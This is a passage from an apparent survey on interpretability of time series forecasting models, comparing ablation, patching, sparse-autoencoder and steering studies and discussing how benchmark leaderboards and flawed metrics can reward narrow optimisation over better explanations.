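Suppose we replace every hidden state in the factory run with the corresponding one from the run without the factory. The network now produces the normalised forecast for a city with no factory, but the last step still adds back 421. The average forecast therefore falls from 460 to 421 instead of 400, only 64% of the full change. If the daily cycle is a sine wave, the factory also raises the standard deviation from 70.7 to 76.3, so the forecast swings by 108 megawatts either side of its average instead of 100.

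No circuit inside the network could account for the missing 36%. A suite should therefore let testers patch the mean and standard deviation, or use pairs of series that share both. The shuffled inputs in Kim and Kim's test keep both the same, since reordering values changes neither. The suite should treat separate pathways, such as the detrending in TimesFM 3, in the same way.

When patches overlap, a tester should replace the hidden states of all the patches that contain an event together. PatchTST's standard patches cover 16 steps and start every eight, so most values belong to two patches. A pulse at steps 17 to 19, for example, is in the patch for steps 9 to 24 and the patch for steps 17 to 32. If the tester replaces only one, the pulse remains in the other, and the tester may wrongly conclude that the model ignores it. After the first attention layer, other positions may also hold information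 about the pulse, so the tester should repeat the test with wider sets of positions.

**The donor series needs the same phase as the original.** If a random donor's daily peak comes 12 hours later, swapping hidden states can move the forecast by up to 200 megawatts at some hours, far more than the 60 megawatts from the factory. For synthetic data, the generator can avoid this by producing matched pairs like those of Jander and colleagues and Yang and colleagues. For real data, a tester can add a level shift or pulse to a recorded series and use the unaltered recording as the donor. The two series then have identical phase and noise, and the only artificial part is the event whose mechanism is being tested.

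## Can findings from different time series models be compared today?

In *Dissecting Chronos*, removing a single feature made the forecasts worse in all 392 tests. But when another team removed more than a quarter of the attention heads from each of three foundation models, the average error rose by only about 4% to 6%. In a third study, multiplying a forecaster's most active features by five hardly changed its forecasts.

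The researchers changed different parts of different models and measured the effect in different units and against different baselines, so these results may not contradict each other, even though they seem to.

### Removing single features from Chronos

In *Dissecting Chronos*, Mishra trained sparse autoencoders on Chronos-T5-Large, a version of the original Chronos with 24 encoder and 24 decoder layers. Each autoencoder has 8,192 features and keeps only the 64 most active ones for each token. To test a feature, Mishra set it to zero, converted the remaining features back into a hidden state and ran the rest of the network. The data were measurements from electricity transformers.

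Mishra also removed features cumulatively, starting with one. The table shows both tests:

| Encoder layer | Features tested | Median rise in CRPS | Largest rise | CRPS, from first to last cumulative removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 64 | 0.95 | 26.32 | 7.05 → 21.54 |
| Middle | 64 | 1.26 | 38.61 | 2.61 → 25.32 |
| Last | 64 | 2.98 | 11.65 | 3.62 → 2.73 |
| Last, larger run | 200 | 2.37 | 2.44 | 3.59 → 3.58 |

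Mishra concludes that every tested feature matters, that the middle layer matters most, and that removing features from the last layer can improve forecasts.

The larger run casts doubt on the first conclusion. Removing any one of its 200 features raised CRPS by nearly the same amount, with a standard deviation of only 0.03. The most likely explanation is that every test replaces the hidden state with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction, which itself raises CRPS. Suppose the intact model has a CRPS of 1.22, the reconstruction alone raises it to 3.57, and removing a feature raises it to 3.59. Compared with the intact model, removing the feature seems to raise CRPS by 2.37, but only 0.02 of that comes from the removal. By the same comparison, removing a feature that was never active would seem to raise CRPS by 2.35.

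The starting values of the cumulative test suggest the same thing. The three smaller runs start at errors of 7.05, 2.61 and 3.62, but the intact model's error on a set of series cannot depend on which layer a researcher edits later. The starting values must therefore already include damage from the reconstruction or the first removal, or a lot of sampling noise, since each forecast used only four samples. So even after the drop to 2.73 in the last layer, the forecasts may still be worse than the intact model's. In the larger run, which used eight samples per forecast, the improvement almost disappeared.

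Shared reconstruction error cannot explain the largest effects in the middle layer, which are about 30 times the median. But these effects are not additive. Removing one feature alone raised CRPS by 38.61, while removing 64 features together, apparently including that one, brought CRPS to only 25.32.

Mishra also labelled features by correlating their activity with known properties of synthetic series, and found that the last encoder layer had the richest set of concepts. The share of features with a label was 4.9% in the early layer, 25.8% in the middle and 59.8% in the last. The share that were active at all was similar, at 4.8%, 23.3% and 54.0%. The apparent growth in concepts may therefore mostly reflect how much of its dictionary each autoencoder used.

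Liu and Xie avoid the reconstruction problem in a case study on PatchTST by comparing the forecast after removing a feature with the forecast from the complete reconstruction. They pair each feature with a control that is active about as often but tracks the chosen pattern less closely. Removing features shared across variables moved the forecast 2.0 to 2.4 times as much as removing their controls. For features specific to one variable, the ratio was 2.97 on one dataset but only 1.06 and 1.30 on the other two. The tests covered a few selected features, with 12 strongly activating samples for each, so the results cannot be generalised to typical features.

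### Removing heads and whole layers

Bao, Vattikuti and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Redundancies in Time Series Foundation Models*, removed much larger parts from five models by setting those parts' outputs to zero. They tested Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM 2.5, Toto and Moirai on GIFT-Eval, a public benchmark with 97 combinations of dataset, frequency and forecast length. They tested the fifth model, Chronos, on simulated chaotic systems because it is slow to run.

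In all five models, removing the middle layers did less harm to performance than removing the first and last. In TimesFM 2.5, removing every attention head in layer 10 barely changed the error on nearly all the datasets, while removing every head in layer 0 raised the error by at least 25% on almost all of them.

Bao and colleagues chose individual heads to remove using the stable rank of the matrix that determines where a head attends. The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. Singular values of 3, 1 and 1 give a stable rank of 11/9, or about 1.2, because one direction dominates, while values of 2, 2 and 2 give 3. They suggest that heads with a high stable rank tend to average broadly over the past, and removing these heads first worked best in several of the most removable layers.

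The table gives the results of the heaviest removals. MASE is the forecast's absolute error divided by that of a simple repeating forecast.

| Model | Attention heads removed | Feed-forward networks removed | Rise in MASE | Rise in CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM 2.5 | 28% | 2 of 20 | 6.1% | 5.9% |
| Toto | 29% | None | 3.5% | 3.6% |
| Toto | 29% | 1 of 12 | 8.5% | 8.7% |
| Toto | 43% | None | 10.1% | 10.0% |
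| Chronos-Bolt | 28% | 6 of 12 | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Chronos-Bolt | 42% | 6 of 12 | 10.7% | 6.4% |

These averages obscure how often the forecasts got worse. For TimesFM 2.5, the error rose by 5% or more in at least 52 of the 97 combinations. The figures may also be optimistic, because Bao and colleagues chose what to remove based on its effect on GIFT-Eval, the same benchmark they used to report results. In their example forecasts, removing the same number of random heads destroyed the seasonal pattern, so the models can work without 28% of their heads only if the right ones are removed.

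Wiliński, Goswami and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models*, found redundancy using a different method. They measured the similarity between the hidden states of different layers and found blocks of neighbouring layers with nearly the same states in the large versions of MOMENT, Chronos and Moirai. They then kept the first and last layer of each block and skipped those in between.

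After fine-tuning, the shortened MOMENT used less than half the memory and forecast about as well. Its squared error rose from 0.287 to 0.296 on one electricity transformer dataset and fell from 3.260 to 2.981 on illness data. Without fine-tuning, the results varied, and some versions did considerably worse. Fine-tuning can train the remaining layers to do what the removed ones did, so the fine-tuned result shows that a smaller model can do the task, but the original model may still have used the removed layers.

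### Can every feature matter if whole layers do not?

A transformer's hidden state is a running total, because each layer adds its output to the state it receives. Suppose one direction in the hidden state represents the recent level of electricity demand. The first ten layers bring it to 460 megawatts, and layer 11 adds 2. If we remove layer 11's output, later layers receive 460 instead of 462, and the forecast barely changes. If we instead remove the demand feature from the hidden state after layer 11, later layers receive 0 instead of 462.

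Layer 11 is dispensable in the layer test, yet the feature test identifies an essential feature "in layer 11". Both results are correct because removing a layer measures what that layer adds, while removing a feature measures what all the layers up to that point have accumulated. Mishra's result for the middle encoder layer is therefore compatible with Bao and colleagues' result, even without considering the other differences between the studies. Mishra studied the encoder of the large Chronos model on measurements from electrical transformers, while Bao and colleagues studied the decoder's hidden states in the smaller base version on chaotic systems.

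A direct comparison would run both tests on the same layer, model and series. It would also include the autoencoder's unaltered reconstruction, so that reconstruction errors are not counted as evidence for the features.

### Do forecasters need superposition?

Superposition means that a network represents more features than its hidden state has dimensions, by giving them overlapping directions. Researchers often use sparse autoencoders to separate these features. *Superposition Is Not Necessary* (Yıldırım, 2026) tested whether PatchTST needs superposition to forecast well.

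The test used a single-layer PatchTST with a hidden state of 16 to 128 dimensions, on eight standard datasets with four forecast lengths each. Yıldırım trained autoencoders on the feed-forward network's internal values, with dictionaries half, one and four times as large as the number of values. If many features overlapped, the largest dictionary should better separate them and preserve the forecasts. But the smallest and largest dictionaries differed by only 0.21 percentage points of squared error on average.

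How much this tells us depends on how much the feed-forward network contributes. On one of the transformer datasets, removing the network raised the error by only 1.2% to 3.5%, so a better dictionary could not have helped much. Electricity use is a better test because removing the network raised the error of 96-step forecasts by 131.4%. The smallest dictionary raised it by 3.28% and the largest by 2.89%. The dictionaries therefore lost 2.5% and 2.2% of the network's contribution, so the extra features hardly helped even here.

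Yıldırım also multiplied the ten most active features by five. The forecasts moved by 0.03 standard deviations on average and never by more than 0.06. However, the most active features may not be the most influential. A comparison with random directions would show whether these shifts are unusually small.

The deliberately narrow conclusion is that a model can forecast competitively without superposition. One good example is enough to support this, but the single-layer model's performance relative to the published three-layer PatchTST varies by dataset. It nearly matches PatchTST on weather and electricity use, but on one electrical transformer dataset its squared error for 336-step forecasts is 16% higher (0.384 against 0.331).

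Sparse features in Chronos do not contradict this. Chronos has to forecast many kinds of series with one set of weights, whereas Yıldırım trained a separate small network for each dataset. An autoencoder can also find useful features where there is no superposition. Active features do not prove superposition either. Yıldırım cites Heap and colleagues (2025), who extracted seemingly interpretable features from transformers with random weights. *Finding the Zeitgeist in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) reports sparse features that match coherent temporal patterns in pretrained forecasters. Running the same analysis on an untrained copy of each model would show how many of these features come from training.

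Liu and Xie's results are also compatible with Yıldırım's, although both studied PatchTST. Liu and Xie report how much more one feature moves the forecast than another, and one feature can have twice the effect of another even when both effects are small, such as shifts of 0.02 and 0.01.

### Why steering works in one study and fails in another

Wiliński and colleagues also steered forecasts. They ran MOMENT and Chronos on constant series and on sine waves, and took the difference between the median hidden states of the two groups, S. They then added it to the hidden states of a new series:

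h ← h + λS

One vector made the outputs for constant series periodic, and a similar vector added a trend. The strength of the edit, λ, was about 1 for MOMENT and 0.1 for Chronos. The edit worked only when it was applied at every position.

Mavani and colleagues had less success with the donor test described earlier, in which they inserted hidden states from series with large upcoming spikes. Toto's forecasts did not become consistently spikier than with other donors. In MOMENT, they measured accuracy instead, and the forecasts did not become consistently more accurate. The two studies edited different properties, and their methods also differed. Wiliński and colleagues changed all the layers at once and used two patterns that are easy to tell apart. Mavani and colleagues changed one layer, and their probe could barely predict the property. In Toto, it explained 10.6% of the variance in future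 spikes, compared with 11.1% for a probe on six simple statistics of the input. The weak effect on the forecasts may only mean that the probe found a poor direction.

Wiliński and colleagues compare the output of their successful steering with the unsteered output, which shows that the edit had an effect. They would also need to add a random vector of the same length as the steering vector to show how much of the effect is specific to the chosen direction.

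Untrained copies also matter when comparing models, because training can raise probe scores by different amounts in different models. On Mavani and colleagues' probe for the sampling interval, Toto scored 0.22 higher than its randomly initialised copy and MOMENT only 0.08 higher, although MOMENT also received half as much history.

### Two works called TimeSAE

Two works from 2026 are both called *TimeSAE*, and their methods have little in common. (Liu and Xie's TSAE is a third.)

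*TimeSAE*, by Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues, mentioned earlier for its heart-trace labels, breaks the input series into features, rebuilds the series from them and checks whether the explained model's output stays the same. Its features describe the data in a way that preserves that output. They are not evidence of what the model's hidden states contain, because the method does not examine the model's internals.

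The other *TimeSAE*, subtitled *Mechanistic Interpretability for Time-Series Foundation Models*, trains an autoencoder on the hidden states of MOMENT. It reports that only about one feature in a thousand is active, that the reconstruction explains 79% of the variance, and that changing single features shifts the forecasts predictably. The unexplained 21% may contain information the model uses, so each edit should again be compared with the unedited reconstruction.

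The faithfulness score that Oublal and colleagues use has the same problem. It is the squared difference between the model's output on the original series and its output on a series rebuilt without the important features, and a higher score is better. Suppose the original output is 10, a complete reconstruction gives 7, and removing the features gives 6.9. The score is 3.1² = 9.61, although removing the features changed the output by only 0.1. Their training penalises reconstructions that change the output, which limits the problem for their own method, but a benchmark would need to subtract the reconstruction error for every method.

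### Six studies side by side

| Study | Model | What the researchers changed | Data | Compared with | Unit of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dissecting Chronos* | Chronos-T5-Large | Single features | Transformer measurements | Original CRPS | Raw CRPS |
| Bao and colleagues | Five foundation models | Heads, feed-forward networks, layers | GIFT-Eval; chaotic systems | Intact model; random heads in examples | Mostly % change in error |
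| Yıldırım | One-layer PatchTST | Dictionary size; ten active features | Eight standard datasets | Other dictionary sizes; intact model | % change in squared error; forecast shift |
| Liu and Xie | PatchTST | Single features | Transformer measurements | Full reconstruction; matched features | Ratio of forecast shifts |
| Wiliński and colleagues | MOMENT, Chronos | A direction in every layer | Synthetic series; heart traces | Unsteered model | Shape of the output |
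| Mavani and colleagues | Toto, MOMENT | Hidden states at one layer | Server and application telemetry | Other donor series | Share of forecasts that change as intended |

No two rows in the table have the same model, data and unit, so nobody can rank these findings by size. For example, we can't tell from the table whether a feature in Chronos matters more than a head in Toto.

### Why raw changes in CRPS are not comparable

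CRPS has the same unit as the data. If we multiply every measurement and forecast by 1,000, CRPS also rises by a factor of 1,000. Suppose researchers remove one component from a model and test it on the city's electricity demand and on a room thermometer:

| Data | CRPS, intact | CRPS, after removal | Raw rise | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand in megawatts | 20 | 25 | 5 | 25% |
| The same demand in kilowatts | 20,000 | 25,000 | 5,000 | 25% |
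| Temperature in degrees | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 100% |

Measured by the raw change in error, the component matters 25 times as much for demand in megawatts as for temperature, or 25,000 times as much if the utility reports demand in kilowatts. Measured relative to the intact model's error, it matters four times as much for temperature as for demand.

Raw averages have the same problem. The average raw rise across megawatts and degrees is 2.6, and nearly all of it comes from demand. The geometric mean of the two error ratios, √(1.25 × 2) = 1.58, gives both datasets equal weight and does not change with the unit. Bao and colleagues use geometric means this way.

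Dividing by the intact model's error can produce a very large percentage when a series is easy to predict, because that error is small. Suppose a simple repeating forecast has an error of 10 on each of two other series, and removing a component raises the model's error from 0.1 to 2.1 on one and from 8 to 10 on the other. The rises are 2,000% and 25% of the intact model's error, but both are 20% of the simple forecast's error.

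The simple forecast is the better default for comparing models because its error does not depend on the model. That error can also be close to zero on a perfectly regular series, so a suite should exclude such series from the average or set a minimum for the denominator. The suite should publish the raw errors of the intact model, the reconstruction, the ablated model and the simple forecast, so that others can calculate either ratio.

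Normalisation corrects for differences in scale, but it does not make removing one feature out of 8,192 comparable with removing six feed-forward networks. For that, a suite could report the number of components removed and give each feature's effect as a share of the effect of removing the whole layer's contribution, as in the electricity calculation above.

### Can the model do the task at all?

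Explaining how a model uses a second channel is pointless if the model ignores that channel. *Foundations without Fundamentals* (Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents SimpleTimeBench, a test suite that can be used to check whether it does. The suite generates series from 28 simple processes, such as straight lines, sine waves, exponential growth and random walks. Each process comes as a single series, as several independent series, and as a series with a second channel that reveals its future.

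Chronos-2, Toto and Moirai, tested without further training, all underestimated exponential growth and made little use of a second channel. On random walks, Chronos-2's error was 1.02 times that of repeating the last value. With a second channel that made a perfect forecast possible, its error was still 0.98 times that of repeating the last value.

Chronos-2's errors fell by 17% to 24% after fine-tuning on such pairs, so its architecture can use the second channel to some extent, although the original weights mostly do not. A researcher looking for the circuit that copies the future from the second channel would find little in the original model and perhaps something in the fine-tuned one.

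The problem also appears in real data. Ghoroghchian and colleagues forecast the flow of the Delaware River with readings from a second station about 14 hours away. The extra readings lowered error by 24% for DLinear, a linear model with 840 parameters (from 8.82 to 6.69), but by only 6% for Chronos-2 (from 7.16 to 6.74). The two models were then almost equally accurate, so a reader could not tell from final accuracy alone which of them used the second station.

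A suite should run this kind of check for each model and task before requiring a method to identify a mechanism. Some failures to respond are correct, because nine of the 28 processes are pure noise, for which the best forecast from a single series is flat. If a model ignores an input it should use, the right explanation is that the model does not use that channel, and a suite should credit a method that finds this.

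### What a suite has to cover

Each requirement follows from a difference that makes current findings hard to compare:

- **Architectures.** The suite needs encoders, causal decoders and models with both, along with at least one simple linear model. Chronos-Bolt kept its performance without half of its feed-forward networks, while Toto was much more sensitive. Explanation methods can also change rank: Liu and Xie's autoencoder had the lowest reconstruction error on PatchTST and iTransformer, but not on the linear model DLinear.
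- **Tokenisation.** The suite should include models that read single values and models that read patches. Chronos and Chronos-Bolt are a useful pair because both build on the same language-model architecture, T5, although they also differ in how they produce forecasts.
- **Tasks.** Nearly all of these studies concern forecasting. Kalnāre, Kitharidis and colleagues (2025) instead used activation patching on a small transformer classifier. A class probability always lies between 0 and 1, while a forecast can have any scale, so both need a normalised effect, such as the share of the original difference that a patch recovers.
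- **Channels.** Each multivariate task should come in one version where a second channel helps and another where it is irrelevant.
- **Data.** Synthetic series provide known answers, and real series show whether a finding survives outside the generator. The suite should also record what each model saw in pretraining. The public versions of Chronos and Chronos-Bolt that Bao and colleagues used had trained on GIFT-Eval, while TimesFM 2.5, Toto and Moirai had not.
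- **Controls.** Every edit to a hidden state needs a random direction of the same size, every autoencoder needs an unaltered reconstruction, and every claim about learned features needs an untrained copy of the model.

Testing every combination would take a lot of compute. Three architectures, two kinds of token, two tasks, one or several channels, and synthetic or real data already give 48 combinations, before any controls or repeated training runs. It would take less compute to train small models in pairs that differ in only one respect, such as patch size, and then check whether the same differences appear in the large public models.

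## Would a leaderboard reward better explanations or only better scores?

If a suite publishes a ranking, researchers will develop their methods against it. Some of the gains will reflect better explanations, but others will come from narrow optimisation, which raises a benchmark score without improving the quality it is meant to measure. Few explanation methods for time series have been developed against a ranking, so most of the evidence comes from anomaly detection, forecasting and the modelling of brain recordings.

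### Routes to a higher score

A method can exploit regularities in a known generator. In one layout that Ismail and colleagues used, the informative box is always in the middle of the series. A map that always highlights that box would match the mask perfectly without using the network. In a benchmark whose planted windows all last 30 steps, smoothing the attributions over about that length would probably raise their scores, even if the network uses only the edges of each window.

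Flaws in the score can also let a method rise in rank without explaining the model any better. On some deletion tests, for instance, the same attributions rank differently with and without their signs, so an author can move up the table by changing the output format.

If submitters choose which models to explain, they can choose easy ones. Suppose a method scores 0.90 on four compiled networks and 0.50 on six ordinarily trained ones. Its average over all ten is 0.66, but a submitter who reports only the compiled networks can publish 0.90. Requiring every submission to cover the same list of models prevents this.

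Luck needs no bad intentions at all. Suppose 50 groups submit methods that are equally good, each with a true score of 0.70. Because the test set is finite, each observed score has a standard error of 0.02. The largest of 50 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected best score is

0.70 + 2.25 × 0.02 = 0.745

The expected best score keeps rising with the number of entries:

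| Equally good entries | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 |
| 5 | 0.723 |
| 10 | 0.731 |
| 50 | 0.745 |
| 1,000 | 0.765 |

A single method with a true score of 0.70 would reach 0.745 only about 1% of the time, so the winner's result looks like a significant improvement to anyone who ignores the other 49 methods. Even if one of the 50 really is better, with a true score of 0.72, it comes first only about 13% of the time. Using four times as many test cases halves the standard error and raises that chance to about 42%.

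These figures assume independent errors. When every method explains the same models on the same series, a difficult test set lowers all the scores together, which does not affect the ranking. With a correlation of 0.75 between the errors, the expected best of 50 scores is about 0.72.

### What happens without a shared test

Selection happens without a leaderboard too, but it is harder to see. An author who tries five datasets and three scores has 15 results to choose from, and readers may see only one. *Neural Latents Benchmark '21* (Pei, Ye and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem in models of brain activity. Researchers tested their models on different datasets, and even those who used the same dataset often reported different metrics.

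Shared tests have also settled comparisons that separate papers could not. InterpBench showed a difference in performance between ACDC and subnetwork probing, and MIB showed that sparse autoencoder features did no better than raw neurons at locating chosen variables. Mueller and colleagues take clear differences between methods as evidence of real progress in the field. A team promoting a new autoencoder would have little reason to publish an unfavourable comparison with raw neurons, which is a good reason for someone outside the team to choose the test.

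### How easy benchmarks looked like progress

Anomaly detectors look for unusual stretches of a series, such as a failing pump or an irregular heartbeat. By 2020, most papers tested them on a few public collections from Yahoo, NASA, Numenta and others. In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, Wu and Keogh (2020) argued that most of the series in these collections had at least one of four flaws, and that much of the reported progress might be an illusion.

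Many of the series were trivial. A single line of code, which flags a point when the jump from the previous value exceeds a threshold, solved 316 of the 367 series in the Yahoo collection. Wu and Keogh searched for the best settings for each series separately, so the code couldn't be deployed as a detector, but its results show that a deep network's success on these series is little evidence of the network's ability.

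Anomalies made up far too much of other series. In some NASA series, one anomalous stretch covered more than half of the test data. Labels were also wrong or incomplete. A series of New York taxi rides has five labelled anomalies, including Thanksgiving and a blizzard, but Wu and Keogh found at least seven more events that were just as unusual, such as Independence Day and a large protest march. A detector that found only those seven would be scored as having seven false alarms and no correct detections. Many recordings also stop when the equipment fails, so a rule that always flags the last point has a good chance of being right.

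Wu and Keogh replaced these collections with the UCR Anomaly Archive, in which each test series has exactly one anomaly. A detector only has to locate it, so its score is the share of series it gets right. For some series, they confirmed the anomaly from independent evidence. In one, a subtle irregularity in a pulse signal coincides with an abnormal beat in a heart trace recorded at the same time. They created other anomalies by altering real data, for example by replacing one step in a recording of a limping person's right foot with a step from the left foot.

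A later collection, TSB-AD, combines 1,070 curated series from 40 sources. *No Scale Left Behind* (2026) explains that TSB-AD provides separate lists of series for tuning and final evaluation, so that authors do not choose settings on the data used for their reported results.

### Repairing the scores as well

The most common score was also flawed because it used point adjustment, a rule that gives a detector credit for a whole anomaly if it flags any step of it. Suppose a series has 1,000 steps, including one anomaly of 100 steps, and a detector flags 5% of steps at random. On average, it flags five steps inside the anomaly and 45 outside. Before adjustment, its precision is 0.10 and its recall is 0.05, which gives an F1 score (the harmonic mean of the two) of 0.07.

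The detector has a 99.4% chance of hitting the anomaly at least once. If it does, point adjustment counts all 100 steps as found. Precision becomes 0.69 (100/145), recall becomes 1, and F1 rises to 0.82. The same rule raised F1 from 0.32 to 0.85 for a detector in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022).

Researchers proposed several replacements. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested them with detectors that have no skill, such as random noise and random walks, on the 250 series of the UCR archive. Lyu counted a score as inflated on a series if a no-skill detector reached at least 90% of the best result from six real detectors. The table shows the share of series with inflated scores:

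| Score | One attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation-F1, which rewards flags close to an anomaly | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| VUS-ROC, an area under the ROC curve with some tolerance in time | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| VUS-PR, the same idea with precision and recall | 2% | 5% | 8% |

With one attempt, the replacements mostly work. With 41, Affiliation-F1 does worse than point adjustment, which no-skill detectors beat on about 76% of series.

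The last two rows differ because anomalies are rare. The median series is anomalous for only 0.34% of its length, in one continuous stretch. A random detector's ROC area therefore depends almost entirely on whether it happens to rank that stretch highly, so the area varies widely around 0.5 and the best of many attempts can be very high. Its precision stays close to 0.34% regardless of the number of attempts.

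Lyu picked the best attempt separately for each series, which exaggerates what one leaderboard entry could gain, because luck averages out when an entry has to use the same settings on all 250 series. The advantage of VUS-PR is also limited, since picking the best of 41 attempts inflated VUS-PR scores on 25% of series in the Numenta collection, where anomalies are more common.

Planted signals often occupy a short window, which favours AUPR over AUROC for scoring attributions. A smooth random map has a fair chance of a high AUROC on any one series, so a suite should not allow a method's settings to vary from series to series.

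### High scores with the wrong dynamics

The Neural Latents Benchmark is the closest precedent for a leaderboard about hidden mechanisms. Its four datasets contain recordings of neurons in monkeys, and the competing models infer a hidden state of the brain area from the neurons' activity. Nobody knows the true hidden state, so the benchmark ranks models by co-smoothing, which measures how well a model predicts the activity of some neurons from the activity of others. The test recordings of the neurons to be predicted stay on a server. Pei and colleagues chose this score because it works for models with any structure, and they acknowledged that very different models can all seem correct.

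Dabholkar and Barak (2024), in *When predict can also explain*, tested whether a high co-smoothing score means that a model has the correct hidden dynamics. They generated activity from a "teacher", a simple model that nearly always cycles through four states, each with its own probabilities of activity. They trained 400 "student" models with 4 to 15 states on the teacher's output.

All 400 students predicted the held-out neurons well. The teacher's states were easy to recover from any student's, but the reverse did not always hold. Some students had states and transitions that the teacher lacked, and the co-smoothing score was a poor guide to which students did. In one student, an extra branch of states led into the correct four-state cycle. These states produced the same activity as the true ones, so they did not make the predictions worse.

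Dabholkar and Barak propose a second score, few-shot co-smoothing. They freeze the student and use only a few trials to fit a new output layer for neurons it has not seen. Suppose the true state stays the same for two time steps. A minimal student uses one state for both steps, while a wasteful one uses two. With k trials, the minimal student has 2k observations for estimating one probability, and the wasteful student has k for each of two. The wasteful student's expected extra error is therefore about twice as large, roughly 1/k instead of 1/(2k). Both errors approach zero as the number of trials grows, so the test can distinguish the students only when data are scarce.

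Among student models with nearly perfect co-smoothing scores, those with fewer extra dynamics did better on a few-shot test with six trials. On one of the benchmark's real datasets, where the true dynamics are unknown, Dabholkar and Barak measured how well they could predict each model's hidden states from those of other models, reasoning that extra dynamics would differ from model to model. Few-shot scores agreed with this measure, but co-smoothing scores did not. Two models with co-smoothing scores of 0.3647 and 0.3643 had clearly different hidden states.

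This check would miss any unnecessary dynamics that all the models share. Dabholkar and Barak also chose the number of trials and another setting so that the score would separate their models. A leaderboard would have to fix both in advance.

The original score was useful because a model that failed it could not have contained the right states, but it did not penalise extra ones. An explanation benchmark has the same problem if it checks only whether a circuit contains the right components, because the complete network always does. Versteeg and colleagues' toolkit penalises extra activity with State R², but calculating State R² requires knowing the original network.

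### A real gain in one score and a loss in another

Holding data back does not guarantee that a gain is worth having. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* presents CaFE, which strengthens one feature of a real series, such as its trend, and measures how closely the change in the forecast matches the change in the true future. It also measures ordinary forecast error. The study fine-tuned Chronos-2 for 10,000 steps on three different objectives, then tested it on series from sources outside the training data:

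| What the training minimised | Change in response error | Change in forecast error |
|---|---|---|
| Response error | −20.79% | +11.83% |
| Forecast error | −4.70% | −6.58% |
| Both | −20.40% | −3.80% |

The first model responded more accurately on new series, so it had not just memorised the training set. A private test set that measured only responses would have shown a large improvement but not the worse forecasts. The third row shows that the two goals are compatible, but a developer who saw only the response score would have had no reason to pursue both.

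Simple methods can also get the best score on a narrow test. On CaFE's trend test, a straight line fitted to the history had the lowest response error in every test collection, ahead of all the foundation models. The test makes a linear trend steeper, which is a change a straight line can follow.

### What each safeguard prevents and misses

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
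| Private test set | Tuning to particular test cases | Flaws in the score; luck among many entries |
| Unfamiliar tasks | Methods that work only on a few well-studied examples | The tasks become familiar after publication |
| Freshly generated mechanisms | Memorised reference answers | Habits of the generator, if its rules stay the same |
| Living benchmark | Leaks from past data | What the model used, because new data do not reveal it |
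| Preregistration | Changing a prediction after seeing the result | Registering many predictions and advertising one |
| Several scores without a total | Hiding a loss on one score behind a gain on another | Authors who mention only their best column |
| Submission limits | Learning about a private test by repeated attempts | Luck across many teams |
| Adversarial entries | Scores that a worthless method can win | Tricks that nobody thought to try |

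MIB combines the first two. Its private test set for the task of completing a sentence with the right name contains names and objects absent from the public data. Mueller and colleagues chose two of their four tasks because researchers had hardly studied them, and they warn that repeated work on the same tasks can improve methods on only a narrow range of inputs.

Regenerating a test set seems practical. CaFE did it ten times, and on short forecasts the rankings from pairs of versions had an average correlation of 0.987. On medium and long forecasts, the ranking never changed. But every version used the same original series and the same eight kinds of alteration, so the stability also reflects how little changed between versions. A suite built on known mechanisms should sometimes introduce new kinds of mechanism, not only new random seeds.

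Testing models on new data does not fix a poor metric either. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) built the forecasting benchmark TIME from 50 datasets that earlier benchmarks had rarely or never used, to reduce the risk that foundation models had already trained on them. In one of their examples, TimesFM 2.5 had a good error score (a MASE of 0.662), but its forecast missed the spikes, which were the series' main feature.

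Living benchmarks go further by scoring only forecasts made before the outcome exists. *LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collects 17 public data streams, including river flow, air quality and bicycle hire, and reports results for the ten that were consistently available. Using CRPS, it compares how eight foundation models rank on live data and on three fixed benchmarks. Chronos-2 came first on all three benchmarks but fell to the bottom group on live data, along with TimesFM 2.5, while Moirai 2.0 and Toto 1.0 rose to the top.

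Wen and colleagues attribute much of this reversal to how well models cope with changing data, but other explanations are possible. The live streams are different datasets, and TimesFM 2.5 and Chronos-2 still had the two best average ranks for squared error. LiveHouse-TS also scores models that supply only a point forecast as if they were certain, which usually raises CRPS, so the ranking could have been affected by which models did this. In a separate comparison over four consecutive weeks, Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM 2.5 and TabPFN-TS each ranked first at some point, which is hard to reconcile with Moirai's overall lead. Most clearly, these results show that a single ranking from one period is unreliable.

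TS-Arena, another platform from 2026, has participants register their forecasts in advance. Wen and colleagues list it as covering three datasets from one domain.

Explanations need a different kind of live test, because tomorrow's electricity demand will show whether a forecast was right but not which past hours the model used. After the deadline, the suite's organisers would choose an intervention, such as doubling the size of the factory or replacing the output of one attention head. Submitters would register how they expect the forecast to change, and the organisers would then run the test. They should publish how many predictions each team registered, since a team with 50 predictions will probably have a good one among them.

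Submission limits only partly correct an inflated winning score. In the earlier example, if ten teams each enter five equally good variants of a method, the expected winning score among the 50 entries is 0.745. Limiting each team to one entry lowers it only to 0.731. Retesting the winner on new cases brings its expected score back to 0.70, however many entries there were.

Adversarial entries are cheap and directly test the scores. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) recommends repeating such tests as models and datasets change, with both random and perfect detectors. For explanations, the worthless entries could include:

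- a smooth random map
- a map that always favours recent values
- an edge detector that highlights sudden changes without opening the network
- a circuit that contains every component
- an explanation of a different network.

The reference answer itself would be the perfect entry, so it should come first. If it does not, or if a worthless entry gets a high score, the organisers should correct how they score entries before ranking any methods.

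### Can anyone use the explanation?

Practical tests provide a check from outside the leaderboard by measuring whether an explanation helps someone find a fault, predict a failure or repair a model.

Stanzione and colleagues tested whether anomaly detectors could locate faults in their storage cluster. For three of the detectors that were best at detecting that something was wrong, they ranked the 171 measurements by how much each contributed to the detector's anomaly score. A useful ranking would put the broken component's measurements first, but all three rankings were almost indistinguishable from random ones.

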